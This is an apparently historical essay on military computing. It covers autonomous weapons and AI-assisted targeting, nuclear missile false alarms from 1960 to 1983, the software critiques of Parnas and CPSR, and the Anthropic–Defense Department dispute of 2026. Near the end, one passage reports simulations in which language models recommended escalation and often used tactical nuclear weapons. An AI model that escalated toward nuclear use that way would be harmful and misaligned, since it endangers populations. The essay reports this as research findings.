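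The American roboticist Ronald Arkin defended such weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot needn't shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target. It also has no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin cited an Army survey from the Iraq war in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

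He proposed an ethical governor, a component between the robot's decision to fire and the weapon. It would check each proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of war, and allow the attack only if it broke none of them and the robot's orders required it. His design also made a human operator explicitly accept responsibility for the mission.

Arkin's governor turns Deane's assurance about commanders into a software rule to hold fire when in doubt. It would work only if the robot could recognise a civilian or a white flag and detect when its identification was uncertain. Arkin admitted that the technology of the time fell short of this. His comparison with soldiers is still fair, because a weapon that makes mistakes may make fewer than a frightened young soldier. American diplomats have made a similar claim in the treaty talks in Geneva. Only realistic tests can establish whether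 the claim is true of a particular weapon, and they would have to include people trying to deceive it, as the North Vietnamese did with sensors.

### AI-assisted targeting since 2023

Armed forces have acknowledged some uses of AI in choosing targets. In November 2023, early in the war in Gaza, the Israeli military described on its website a system called the Gospel, which quickly extracts potential targets from intelligence and recommends them to an analyst. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked what it found. In Ukraine, some drones can lock on to a target the operator has chosen and fly the last stretch alone if jamming cuts the radio link.

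A person chooses or approves the target in each of these cases, as the officers at Nakhon Phanom did, so none fits the description of an autonomous weapon.

The most serious allegations are that people approved targets with little scrutiny. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army used it although a check had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

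If the officers' figures are right, one person working at that speed could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the military's records. GAO faced a similar problem when it tried to work out what the bombs had hit in Laos.

The old objection about distinguishing civilians from combatants applies to these systems in a different form. Igloo White treated a place as hostile and then looked for movement in it. Lavender, as the officers described it, rated individual people by how closely their data resembled those of known militants. Such a system uses far more information than ground vibrations, and could in principle spare a civilian whom Igloo White would have bombed. Its mistakes are also harder to detect. Anyone who knew where the hostile zone was could ask whether villagers lived there, but a man whose phone records resemble a militant's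 may never learn that a computer has compared them.

Deane's answer depends on a reviewer having enough time and information to doubt the machine's advice. Twenty seconds allows little of either, and people tend to accept a machine's advice even when they have longer. The officer who approves the target can still be blamed, so Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise. But if anyone decided that 20 seconds and a 10 per cent error rate were good enough, that person deserves a larger share of the blame.

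Arkin designed his governor to stop attacks that break the law. The systems that armed forces have acknowledged since 2023 mostly help them find more targets, so experience with these systems can't yet show whether he was right.

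## False alarms in missile warning and errors in air defence

Officers who called air strikes in Laos often had no second source to check a sensor against, but the American officers who watched for a Soviet nuclear attack did. In 1979 and 1980, that source helped them recognise several false alarms within minutes.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the warning system for the Senate. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because the two methods depend on different physical effects, something that fools one will probably not fool the other. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to other command posts, including the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC),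 which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. These posts also received some data directly from the sensors.

A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. If the data looked suspicious, duty officers held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. The highest-level conference, which would include the president, had never been held.

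### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960 an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and NORAD received a report of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. Radars of this kind gave about 15 minutes' warning. Wright (2015) notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that some accounts describe staff calmly checking the system, while others describe panic. The radar was working properly and had detected a large object coming over the horizon, but the 99.9 per cent figure covered only the possibilities its designers had considered, which did not include the moon. Scientists found a reliable fix within weeks.

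On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass attack that was a simulation for testing NORAD's computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that test software had somehow passed into the live display and that NORAD could not reproduce the failure. It therefore calls early press reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion.

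Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. Officers noticed anomalies like this within a minute and judged the attack false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

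Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, told a more alarming story in his memoirs. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute away from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and Brown's memo does not mention the calls.

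Early on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that SAC told some 100 B-52 crews to start their engines. Officers soon doubted the attack because the sensors had detected nothing and the missile counts followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. A command aircraft in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

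The cause was a faulty chip worth 46 cents. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages formatted like real attack reports, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. Borning points out that the messages carried none of the standard checks for errors. A very simple check is to send the sum of the digits as well. If NORAD had computed the sum before the digits reached the faulty chip, a computer that received 200 with a sum of 0 would have rejected the message. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending. Its engineers left the system as it was, hoping the error would recur. It did on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

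Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol infer in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The satellites were supposed to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars at most 15, so waiting for the radars would have used up half the time. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles, and he reported a false alarm.

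Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives reasons to doubt popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Under Soviet procedure, leaders could respond to an alarm by issuing a preliminary command, which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The general staff would then normally wait until it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov's judgment still mattered, because a preliminary command in a tense autumn would have removed one of the remaining barriers to a launch.

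### The Senate report and the federal audit

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the June alarms, concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. The electronics had failed, but people had correctly judged the data to be false, and in that sense "the total system worked properly". They thought SAC had been right to start the bombers' engines, since the aircraft need those minutes to escape and cannot attack without further orders.

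GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for a House committee, stated that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were describing much the same events, and their conclusion has better support on the narrow question of a launch, because nobody had come near to ordering one. GAO's wording is easier to defend if it refers to Moscow's reaction. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and American officials sent a reply that one State Department adviser considered gratuitously insulting.

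The senators and the auditors also disagreed about the cause of NORAD's computer problems. Hart and Goldwater blamed slow purchasing rules, under which the government bought warning computers the same way it bought payroll machines. GAO found no evidence that these rules had delayed the system or caused the false alarms. It traced the delays to divided management and an order that NORAD use standard military computers that were inadequate for the job. It traced the false alarms to faulty procedures and missing software checks.

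To deal with each known fault, NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, changed the format of the line-test messages and installed a display of outgoing warnings. According to a military history released by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also told commanders in June 1980 not to move forces in response to unconfirmed computer-generated warnings. These changes made the same accidents less likely, but GAO conceded that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

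Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. An officer who has seen many false alarms may be slow to believe a true one, and a rule requiring more confirmation makes that mistake more likely.

### How likely an alarm was to be real

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences on possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or 98 a year. These were the lowest-level conferences, and only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference. Another 3,703 routine conferences dealt with things like harmless heat sources and changes to the sensors.

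Nobody knows how likely a Soviet attack was. Suppose the chance was 1 per cent a year, and that a real attack would have produced one alarm. Then:

- real alarms expected per year: 0.01
- false alarms per year: 98
- share of alarms that are real: 0.01 ÷ 98.01, or about 1 in 9,800

An officer who knew only that a conference had begun should therefore have been almost certain that there was no attack, even if the sensors never miss a real missile, because real attacks are much rarer than things that resemble them. Four incidents went to the second level, where the same assumption gives about a 1 in 270 chance of a real attack.

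A second sensor changes the odds considerably. Suppose that radars always detect a real attack and wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000. If both the satellites and the radars report missiles, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1 in 9,800 to about 1 in 11. This assumes that the two kinds of sensor fail independently. In 1979 and June 1980, the false numbers appeared on NORAD's processed displays while the sensors showed nothing, so the check worked as intended.

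The odds that an alarm is real also depend on politics. If the chance of attack in a severe crisis were 1 per cent a day, about 1 alarm in 28 would be real, even with the same equipment. Officers would have good reason to take alarms more seriously, but they would also be more likely to believe a false one.

Officers did not treat all alarms alike, as the calculation does. Many alarms came from real Soviet test launches, and according to a Pentagon paper released by the National Security Archive, staff usually dismissed these quickly because the missiles were heading elsewhere. The alarm of March 1980 began with a Soviet exercise in which one missile's possible path included Alaska and part of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected the launch, and the conference ended in five minutes.

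### Borning's case against launch on warning

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had not come close to causing a war. He thought a single computer error was unlikely to cause one in peacetime, but he worried that several things might go wrong together during a crisis.

He took an example from November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. In one night American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Each report made the others more believable. By the 1980s each side could also see the other's forces go on alert,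 so it could mistake a precaution for a sign of attack.

Borning argued that better engineering could not remove this danger. A mathematical proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification covers everything that might happen. A proof would not have helped at Thule, because the specification left out the moon. Smith (1985) discussed these limits in a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. Engineers normally find omissions by using a system under real conditions, but they cannot use a warning system in a real nuclear crisis unless one occurs. Borning made the same objection to missile-defence software.

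He therefore opposed launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. Its supporters worried, with reason, that a country that waited might lose its land-based force, because missiles had become accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed that, if American submarines became vulnerable, the United States should be ready to launch about 50 missiles on satellite evidence alone and arm them in flight by coded command. Garwin calculated that the risk of random noise imitating the launch code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

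Borning called the arithmetic correct but misleading, because the proposal gave up radar confirmation and the calculation counted only the risk of a random code. The Soviet Union would also see 50 missiles coming and would not know they were unarmed. Borning's objection is convincing because none of the four false alarms involved a counterfeit launch code, but it doesn't solve the problem of vulnerable silos. To address that problem, he discussed a proposal by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, to wait 24 hours before any retaliation. This would remove the pressure to decide in minutes, but only if the president could still reach the submarines a day after a nuclear attack.

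Officially, launch on warning was only an option. Blair testified that American forces were in practice "operationally geared" for it.

### Clifford Johnson's lawsuit

Clifford Johnson asked the federal courts to declare launch-on-warning capability unconstitutional. A district court dismissed his case against Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger on 18 July 1984. His lawyer argued the appeal before the Ninth Circuit a year later, according to the transcript, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985). In 1987, Borning still described a lawsuit by Johnson as current.

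According to Borning, Johnson argued that a standing arrangement to launch within minutes is unconstitutional for two reasons. It takes away Congress's exclusive power to declare war, and it unlawfully passes the president's powers to subordinates because the president has no time to decide. The argument about computers follows from the second reason. If an officer must act within a few minutes and knows about the attack only from a screen, the computer's output in effect determines the officer's decision.

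The government could answer that a person still had to give the order, but this is less reassuring under a policy that would require a decision before officers could investigate. Hart and Goldwater made the same point about human control when they wrote that Americans depended on computers but "we are not controlled by them". That was a fair description of June 1980, when nobody was under pressure to launch.

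American judges generally leave military strategy to Congress and the president as a "political question". A plaintiff must also show a particular injury to himself, which is difficult when the danger threatens everyone equally. Neither rule depends on whether Johnson was right about the warning system, so the dismissal does not settle whether he was.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracking with computer displays. The Navy's inquiry found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner climbing on a normal commercial route. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship, and they identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

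Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the American frigate *Stark* the year before. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously.

The missile-warning officers on 3 June 1980 had roughly as much time as the crew of the *Vincennes*, and they correctly dismissed the warning. They were working in peacetime and expected a fault, whereas the crew was in combat and expected an attack. Borning had predicted in 1987 that officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning during a conflict. One case can't prove a general rule, but the shooting down of the airliner is better evidence for his prediction than any of the four false alarms.

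The crew were not solely to blame, because even correct data can be hard for a frightened person to use. The large displays did not show altitude directly, so sailors had to read changing numbers on small screens and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, William Crowe, recommended a better display.

Relatives of the dead sued the United States and several defence contractors. In *Koohi v. U.S.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims because American law bars such suits over combat. The United States later paid the families compensation without admitting liability.

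### What near misses can show

A near miss is good evidence that a particular fault can happen. The 1960 false alarm showed that the designers of a warning system can overlook something. A near miss is also evidence about safeguards, because somebody caught the error. Separate lines from the sensors proved useful in both 1979 and 1980, when they exposed the false data. Petrov's case is weaker evidence of a sound design, because he relied partly on a guess about how Americans would start a war. If the reflections had produced 200 reported launches, the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack.

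Near misses are much less useful for estimating how likely an accidental war is. No false alarm caused one in the 66 years from 1960 to 2026. If the risk had been 4.5 per cent every year, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of no such war in that time. The record is therefore evidence against an annual risk much above that level, but we cannot use it to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 1 in 10,000. This calculation also assumes that the risk stayed the same, which it surely did not.

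The record is also incomplete. NORAD estimated that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but it kept no records of these failures before June 1980. According to Borning, the Pentagon said it would not have made the known alarms public if the press had not heard of them. The public did not learn of another alarm, on 28 May 1980, until decades later. In 1987 Borning could not find out whether Soviet systems had ever failed in this way, although Petrov's alarm had happened four years earlier.

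According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials were too reassured by their successes. The officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and paid less attention to the design that had let a small fault spread. Sagan also pointed out that the same alarms could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

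### AI and the decision to launch

The United States, Britain and France jointly committed in 2022 to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should maintain this control. Russia joined neither statement. Its nuclear doctrine, as amended in 2024, allows nuclear use on "reliable data" of a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig warns that this provision doesn't make launch on warning Russia's preferred option. He also reports that Soviet officials discussed a system that would retaliate automatically if the leadership was dead, but that the system never operated in that mode.

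The promises rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they don't cover how a president learns of an attack. People controlled the decision in June 1980 too, and they got it right because they could compare NORAD's processed numbers with the raw sensor data. Borning was already worried about "data fusion", in which software merges many sources into a single picture. An AI system that does this well might recognise a moonrise or a glint of sunlight faster than any officer. But if the officer sees only the merged picture, he has nothing to compare it with when it is wrong. Displaying the sensor data separately would preserve that check.

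The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* takes a stricter view and would exclude AI from the most critical nuclear systems, because engineers cannot give sufficient assurance that it will work safely. Wiener's argument about speed supports excluding AI where an action is irreversible. It is a weaker argument against using AI as an additional check on an alarm, provided that the absence of a warning from the AI cannot overrule the other checks.

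Researchers have also tested how language models behave in invented crises. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation considerably more often than others. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated crises in which three newer models played the leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of these simulations.

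These results are a good reason not to let such models advise a president without much more testing, but they are poor evidence of what a model would do in a warning centre. A player in Payne's games had to outmanoeuvre a rival, whereas Petrov had to decide whether the missiles existed. A more relevant test would give a model the conflicting displays of 3 June 1980, first in a peacetime scenario and then in the middle of a war, and check whether it still reported that the sensors showed nothing.

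## Computer professionals against military computing

Some computer specialists opposed military uses of their work from the 1940s onward, at first mainly because of what the weapons would do to people, and later also because they doubted that the machines would work. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas, who was advising the Pentagon on a planned American missile defence, argued that its computers would have to aim and fire within minutes the first time they were used in a real battle. That would leave no time for checks like those made by the officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when they compared NORAD's numbers with the sensors.

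### From Wiener's letter to the protest of 1969

A researcher at a large aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener for a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war, to use in a guided missile project. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his refusal in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He wrote that the atomic scientists had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He therefore had to take responsibility for whom he told. That month he cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it, according to Strand, in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*.

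One of Wiener's premises was too strong. He wrote that guided missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and would not protect civilians at home. Armed forces later used these missiles against ships and tanks, and to shoot down aircraft and rockets heading for cities.

Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop anything. The paper belonged to the government, and he told the researcher to ask for it there. In *Pure Science*, a column for the socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". Wiener said he wanted to raise the moral issue in public, and he sent the letter to other scientists so they could make up their own minds.

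Edmund Berkeley tried to make this individual decision a duty of the whole profession. He had helped found the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer specialists, in 1947. A year later he left his job at the Prudential insurance company, which had forbidden him to work on preventing nuclear war even in his own time. In 1958 he took up social responsibility in his magazine, *Computers and Automation*, and chaired an ACM committee on the subject. He held that computer specialists should not let their employers decide for them whether their work did good or harm. Some readers objected that a technical magazine should stick to technical matters. At the ACM's anniversary dinner in 1972, Berkeley told colleagues who worked on weapons to stop, and part of the audience walked out.

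In 1969 computer professionals began to use their expertise to argue against a specific system, Safeguard, a network of radars and interceptor missiles that President Richard Nixon had proposed. Daniel McCracken, who wrote programming textbooks, organised a group called Computer Professionals Against ABM (anti-ballistic missiles). Its members doubted that such complex software would work the first time anyone needed it. That year J. C. R. Licklider, who had run the Pentagon's computing research, argued that engineers find a program's faults by using it, and that nobody could use a missile defence until a nuclear attack came. Borning later made the same point about warning systems.

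The Army opened one Safeguard site in North Dakota in October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted almost immediately to shut it down. Nobody ever attacked the site, so we can't tell from its brief operation whether the critics were right.

### Strategic Computing and its vehicle

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded much of American computer science, announced the $600 million Strategic Computing programme. According to *Computing, research, and war*, an article in the ACM's journal, the military had been the main supporter of AI research for decades but had not tied it to specific products before the 1980s. The programme was tied to three products: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" to assist Air Force crews, and a battle management system for the Navy.

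DARPA wanted the vehicle to follow roads at first, and later to plan its own route across open country and avoid obstacles, for example on reconnaissance. It carried no weapon. The company Martin Marietta built it and tested it near Denver. The early version worked roughly as follows:

1. A camera on the vehicle took a picture of the ground ahead.
2. A program sorted the picture into road and not-road, largely by colour and brightness.
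3. The program calculated where the edges of the road lay in front of the vehicle.
4. Another program plotted a path between the edges and steered along it.

A shadow across the tarmac could make the second step fail, because it made part of the road look different from the rest. In May 1985 the vehicle covered about a kilometre of empty road at about 3 km/h. Two years later it reached about 20 km/h, but changing light still caused it to make errors, and DARPA gave up the project at the end of the decade.

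### The assessment of 1984

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as an electronic mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had helped build the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1984 he and two colleagues, the computer scientist Brian Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of Strategic Computing.

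Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argued that a computer system, with or without AI, may act inappropriately in a situation its makers did not anticipate. The expert systems of the time did well only in narrow fields whose rules specialists could write down. In battle, the enemy deliberately creates situations that no written rules cover. A soldier can then use common sense, which no program had. They concluded that people should not use such systems to make decisions that could have devastating consequences.

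DARPA's reason for automation also worried them. The agency said in its plan that defence against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that it would probably rely almost completely on automated systems. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told President Ronald Reagan that he was out of the decision-making process. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, replied that he certainly had not.

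One objection to the assessment is that people also act badly in situations they did not foresee, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did four years later. The assessment therefore supports keeping machines out of a decision only where people would handle surprises better and have time to do so. It also did not condemn all military computing. *Computing, research, and war* was similarly moderate, holding that professionals had to examine and debate military work but did not have to refuse it. Its writers taught a course on the subject at the University of California, Irvine, in 1987, and one of their students wrote of having to think about "what I am willing and not willing to do".

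### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly from space. The computer scientist Jonathan Jacky believes his June 1985 *Atlantic* article was the first in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious problem for the project. He collected his writings of the period in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

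Parnas resigned from the Pentagon's advisory panel on the project's computing that same month. He was not a pacifist, and he had worked for years on software for Navy aircraft. He explained his resignation in eight short essays, which *American Scientist* published that autumn. His main argument runs as follows:

1. **Unknown specification.** To write the program, engineers must know what warheads and decoys will look like to the sensors and how they will move. The Soviet Union controlled both, and could change them after the engineers had finished.
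2. **No realistic test.** Nobody can stage an attack by thousands of warheads, with nuclear explosions disrupting the sensors. A simulation contains only what its authors thought of, so it leaves out the same surprises as the program.
3. **No repair in use.** Programmers normally correct military software after it fails in the field. A missile attack would be over within about half an hour, and there might never be a second one.

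Parnas also explained why a small number of tests provides weaker evidence about software than about a bridge. A bridge that carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will carry 15. A program can take different paths depending on many conditions, and success on one path does not guarantee success on another. A program that depends on only 30 yes-or-no conditions has 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years.

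He concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the system, though he did not conclude that it was certain to fail. The United States would therefore keep its own missiles, and the Soviet Union would build more in case the defence worked.

### The case for a decentralised design

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985. Its members agreed that software was a central difficulty, and they criticised the Pentagon's contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and the software last. But they thought engineers could manage the problem with a different design. They proposed many battle stations that would exchange little information and could each fight alone, instead of one huge program that directed the whole battle. Two stations might sometimes waste ammunition by shooting at the same missile, but the software would be much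 simpler. Engineers could also test a single station far more thoroughly than the whole system.

Suppose there are 100 stations, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in battle. If they fail independently, about 90 will work, and it is very unlikely that fewer than 80 will. But if they all run the same program, there might instead be a 10 per cent chance that the attack triggers a fault that stops every station. The average number of working stations is 90 in both cases, but only the first defence is reliable.

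Parnas and Weizenbaum debated two members of the Eastport panel, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, at MIT that October. Parnas denied that the stations could be as independent as the panel supposed, since they needed each other's data to tell warheads from decoys. He also noted that each station would still face an unknown enemy without having been realistically tested.

Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories cited the telephone network as proof that engineers could build a system as large and resilient as a missile defence would have to be. But engineers had improved the telephone network over decades of daily use, which Licklider had said a missile defence could never have. The network was also vulnerable to a fault shared by its switches. In January 1990, an error in new software in AT&T's long-distance switches caused failures that spread from one switch to the next and disrupted calls across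 the United States for nine hours.

The defenders' better argument was that a defence that stopped only half of an attack might still deter it by making a Soviet planner unsure of the result. Parnas's argument is weaker against this more modest aim than against Reagan's original promise. But a commander who doesn't know whether the defence will stop half the missiles or none can't plan around it either. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came close to Parnas's view when it reported that no amount of peacetime testing could rule out a catastrophic software failure in the first battle.

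### Which limits have lasted

The United States never built the system, so no battle has tested Parnas's forecast directly. The Patriot missile gave a partial test in the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and its binary arithmetic could not represent a tenth exactly. After the computer had run continuously for about 100 hours, its clock was off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the computer looked for it in the wrong place.

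The designers had expected crews to run a Patriot for much shorter periods, so the accident supports the point that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made about unforeseen situations. It also illustrates the third step of Parnas's argument. The Army had already written a correction after Israeli users noticed the problem, but it reached Dhahran the day after the accident.

Shorter-range defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which has shot down thousands of rockets since 2011, have shown that computers can direct interceptions. But this does not refute Parnas's argument, because Iron Dome's engineers can study each attack before the next, whereas a defence against a full nuclear strike would still have to work the first time.

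The autonomous vehicle's limits came from the software of the 1980s. In 2004 no vehicle finished DARPA's 142-mile race across the Mojave Desert, but five completed a similar course the next year. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Engineers overcame the problem of shadows largely by training software on examples instead of writing a rule for each kind of road.

Learning from examples widens the range of situations a machine can handle, so the 1984 claim that AI works only in narrow fields no longer holds. The claim about unforeseen situations still holds in a weaker form. Developers can train a vehicle on millions of miles of traffic in which other drivers aren't trying to fool it, but an enemy will try to fool a machine by looking for situations its training data left out. Neither more computing power nor a better programming language solves this problem.

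### Refusals since 2018

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". The company replied that its software was for non-offensive uses and only flagged images for people to review, but it decided not to renew its contract for the project. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

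Fenwick's judgment on Wiener applies here too. Other companies took over the work on Maven, which produced the image-recognition software that US Central Command used to find targets in 2024. Google dropped its promise in 2025. Employees have also had less success since 2018. Microsoft's management rejected a 2019 protest against supplying headsets to the Army, and Google fired dozens of people in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel.

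A refusal can matter more when the supplier itself withdraws a service the customer is using. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Weizenbaum warned in 1976 that machines would make this kind of eavesdropping possible.

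### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about two uses of Anthropic's model Claude. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the sequence, mostly from facts that neither side disputed:

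- On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- On 26 February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
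- On 4 March Anthropic received the formal letter. The same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating for the department, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".
- On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI was not reliable enough for them, and he offered to help improve it. Because he did not object to such weapons in principle, his position is closer to the 1984 assessment than to that of Wiener, who wanted no part in missiles however well they worked. Nothing in the statement suggests that Amodei took the argument from either.

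Amodei's objection to surveillance would apply even to a perfectly reliable system. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. A critic can agree and still say that Congress, not a supplier, should change the law.

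Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, argued that a company may decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto. Michael said in a declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms. Those terms were only a contractual promise, because Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude, or change or shut down a model once it is in place. This weakens the charge of a veto, though a commander might still hesitate to rely on a tool whose supplier could sue over its use.

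The two courts applied different laws and reached opposite results:

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A 2010 provision on military purchasing | The 2018 supply chain security act |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
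| Reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government instead cited a lack of trust, which it traced largely to Anthropic's statements in the press. She also found that the company had no fair chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

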